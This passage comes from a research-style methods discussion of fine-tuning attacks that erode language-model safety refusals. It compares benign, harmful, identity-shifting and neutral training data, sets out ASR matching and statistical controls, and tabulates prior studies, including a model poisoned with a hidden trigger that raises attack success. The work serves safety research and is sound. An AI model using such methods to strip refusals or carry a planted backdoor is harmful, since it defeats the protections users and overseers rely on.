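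Models are best matched at a mid-range ASR. In the example, subtracting 10 and subtracting 20 both give an ASR of 100%, so two models matched near the top of the scale, like Leong and colleagues' pair, could still have changed by very different amounts.

Equal ASR on one test doesn't guarantee that two models are equally safe, either. In Zhang and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, ASR was 45.2% after training on SAMSum and 45.5% after training on harmful data designed to plant a hidden trigger. When the trigger appeared in the request, however, the second model's ASR rose to 82.4%. Researchers should therefore match models on several sets of requests, including some that resemble the training data.

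### A fairer experiment

A fair test would start from one aligned model whose base version is also available, and fine-tune copies of it on different data:

- Benign data that is known to erode refusals, such as Alpaca.
- Harmful requests with compliant answers.
- Identity-shifting dialogues.
- Neutral data, meaning harmless examples that leave refusals intact. This would show which internal changes follow from any fine-tuning. Orca is a candidate, given Kim and colleagues' result.

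The recovery tests would also need a control model that has never had safety training. All copies should be trained with the same trainable weights, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, on answers of similar length and format.

These conditions conflict with matching on ASR, because harmful data usually raises ASR more in the same number of steps. One solution is to dilute the harmful or identity-shifting examples with neutral ones, adjusting the proportion until ASR matches the benign copy's, perhaps at 20%, 40% and 60% ASR. Every copy would then take the same number of steps. Researchers could also save early checkpoints from undiluted harmful runs, at the same ASR levels, to check that dilution hadn't changed the result.

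The copies should also match in general capability, with similar MMLU scores and equally coherent answers. If the benign copy lost much more capability than the harmful one, it would be better to use a lower learning rate for all the copies than a different one for each.

Chance variation is a serious problem for these comparisons. With 330 test requests and an attack success rate of 20%, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way. Researchers should therefore use different requests for matching copies and for the final measurements, or they may select copies that match only by luck.

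Differences between training runs can be much larger. The GSM8K runs by He and colleagues had a standard deviation of 17.5 points. If an outcome varied that much, the estimated difference between two kinds of data would have a standard error of 17.5 points with two runs of each (Guo and colleagues used two seeds), and still nearly 8 points with ten.

Finally, researchers should test every copy of the model with the same full set of measurements: refusal prefixes, probes, patching, weight comparisons and the number of safety examples needed for recovery. Each existing study meets some of these conditions.

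| Study | What it gets right | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues | Harmful and identity-shifting copies of one model, matched on harmfulness | No benign copy; scores near the maximum |
| Kazdan and colleagues | All three kinds of data, 5,000 examples each, with the same prefix and judge | ASR of 47%, 73% and 96%; no base-model control |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Safety at One Shot* | All three kinds of data, three model families and one repair method | Llama's ASR was 7.6–30.9% after benign training and 84.5–95.5% after harmful or identity-shifting training; different system prompts |
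| Springer and colleagues | Selected Alpaca examples and bad medical advice left one model about equally harmful (3.70 and 3.65 out of 5) | No correction for the size of the weight changes; small models |
| *TamperBench* | The same search over training settings for benign and harmful data | Benign data consists of book passages, so the format differs too |

*TamperBench* comes closest to removing the confounds caused by training settings. It uses 1,350 benign examples with no harmful ones mixed in, and tries the same range of settings on the benign and harmful data. Kazdan and colleagues come closest on the behavioural test. They would mainly need to save checkpoints from their harmful and identity-shifting runs earlier, when the attack success rate (ASR) matches the ordinary model's 47%.

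Training time is unlikely to have prevented a fuller experiment. One pass over Dolly took Kim and colleagues about 45 minutes on two workstation graphics cards. At that rate, five runs for each of the four kinds of data and for the control without safety training would take less than a day, though finding matched copies and measuring them would take longer.
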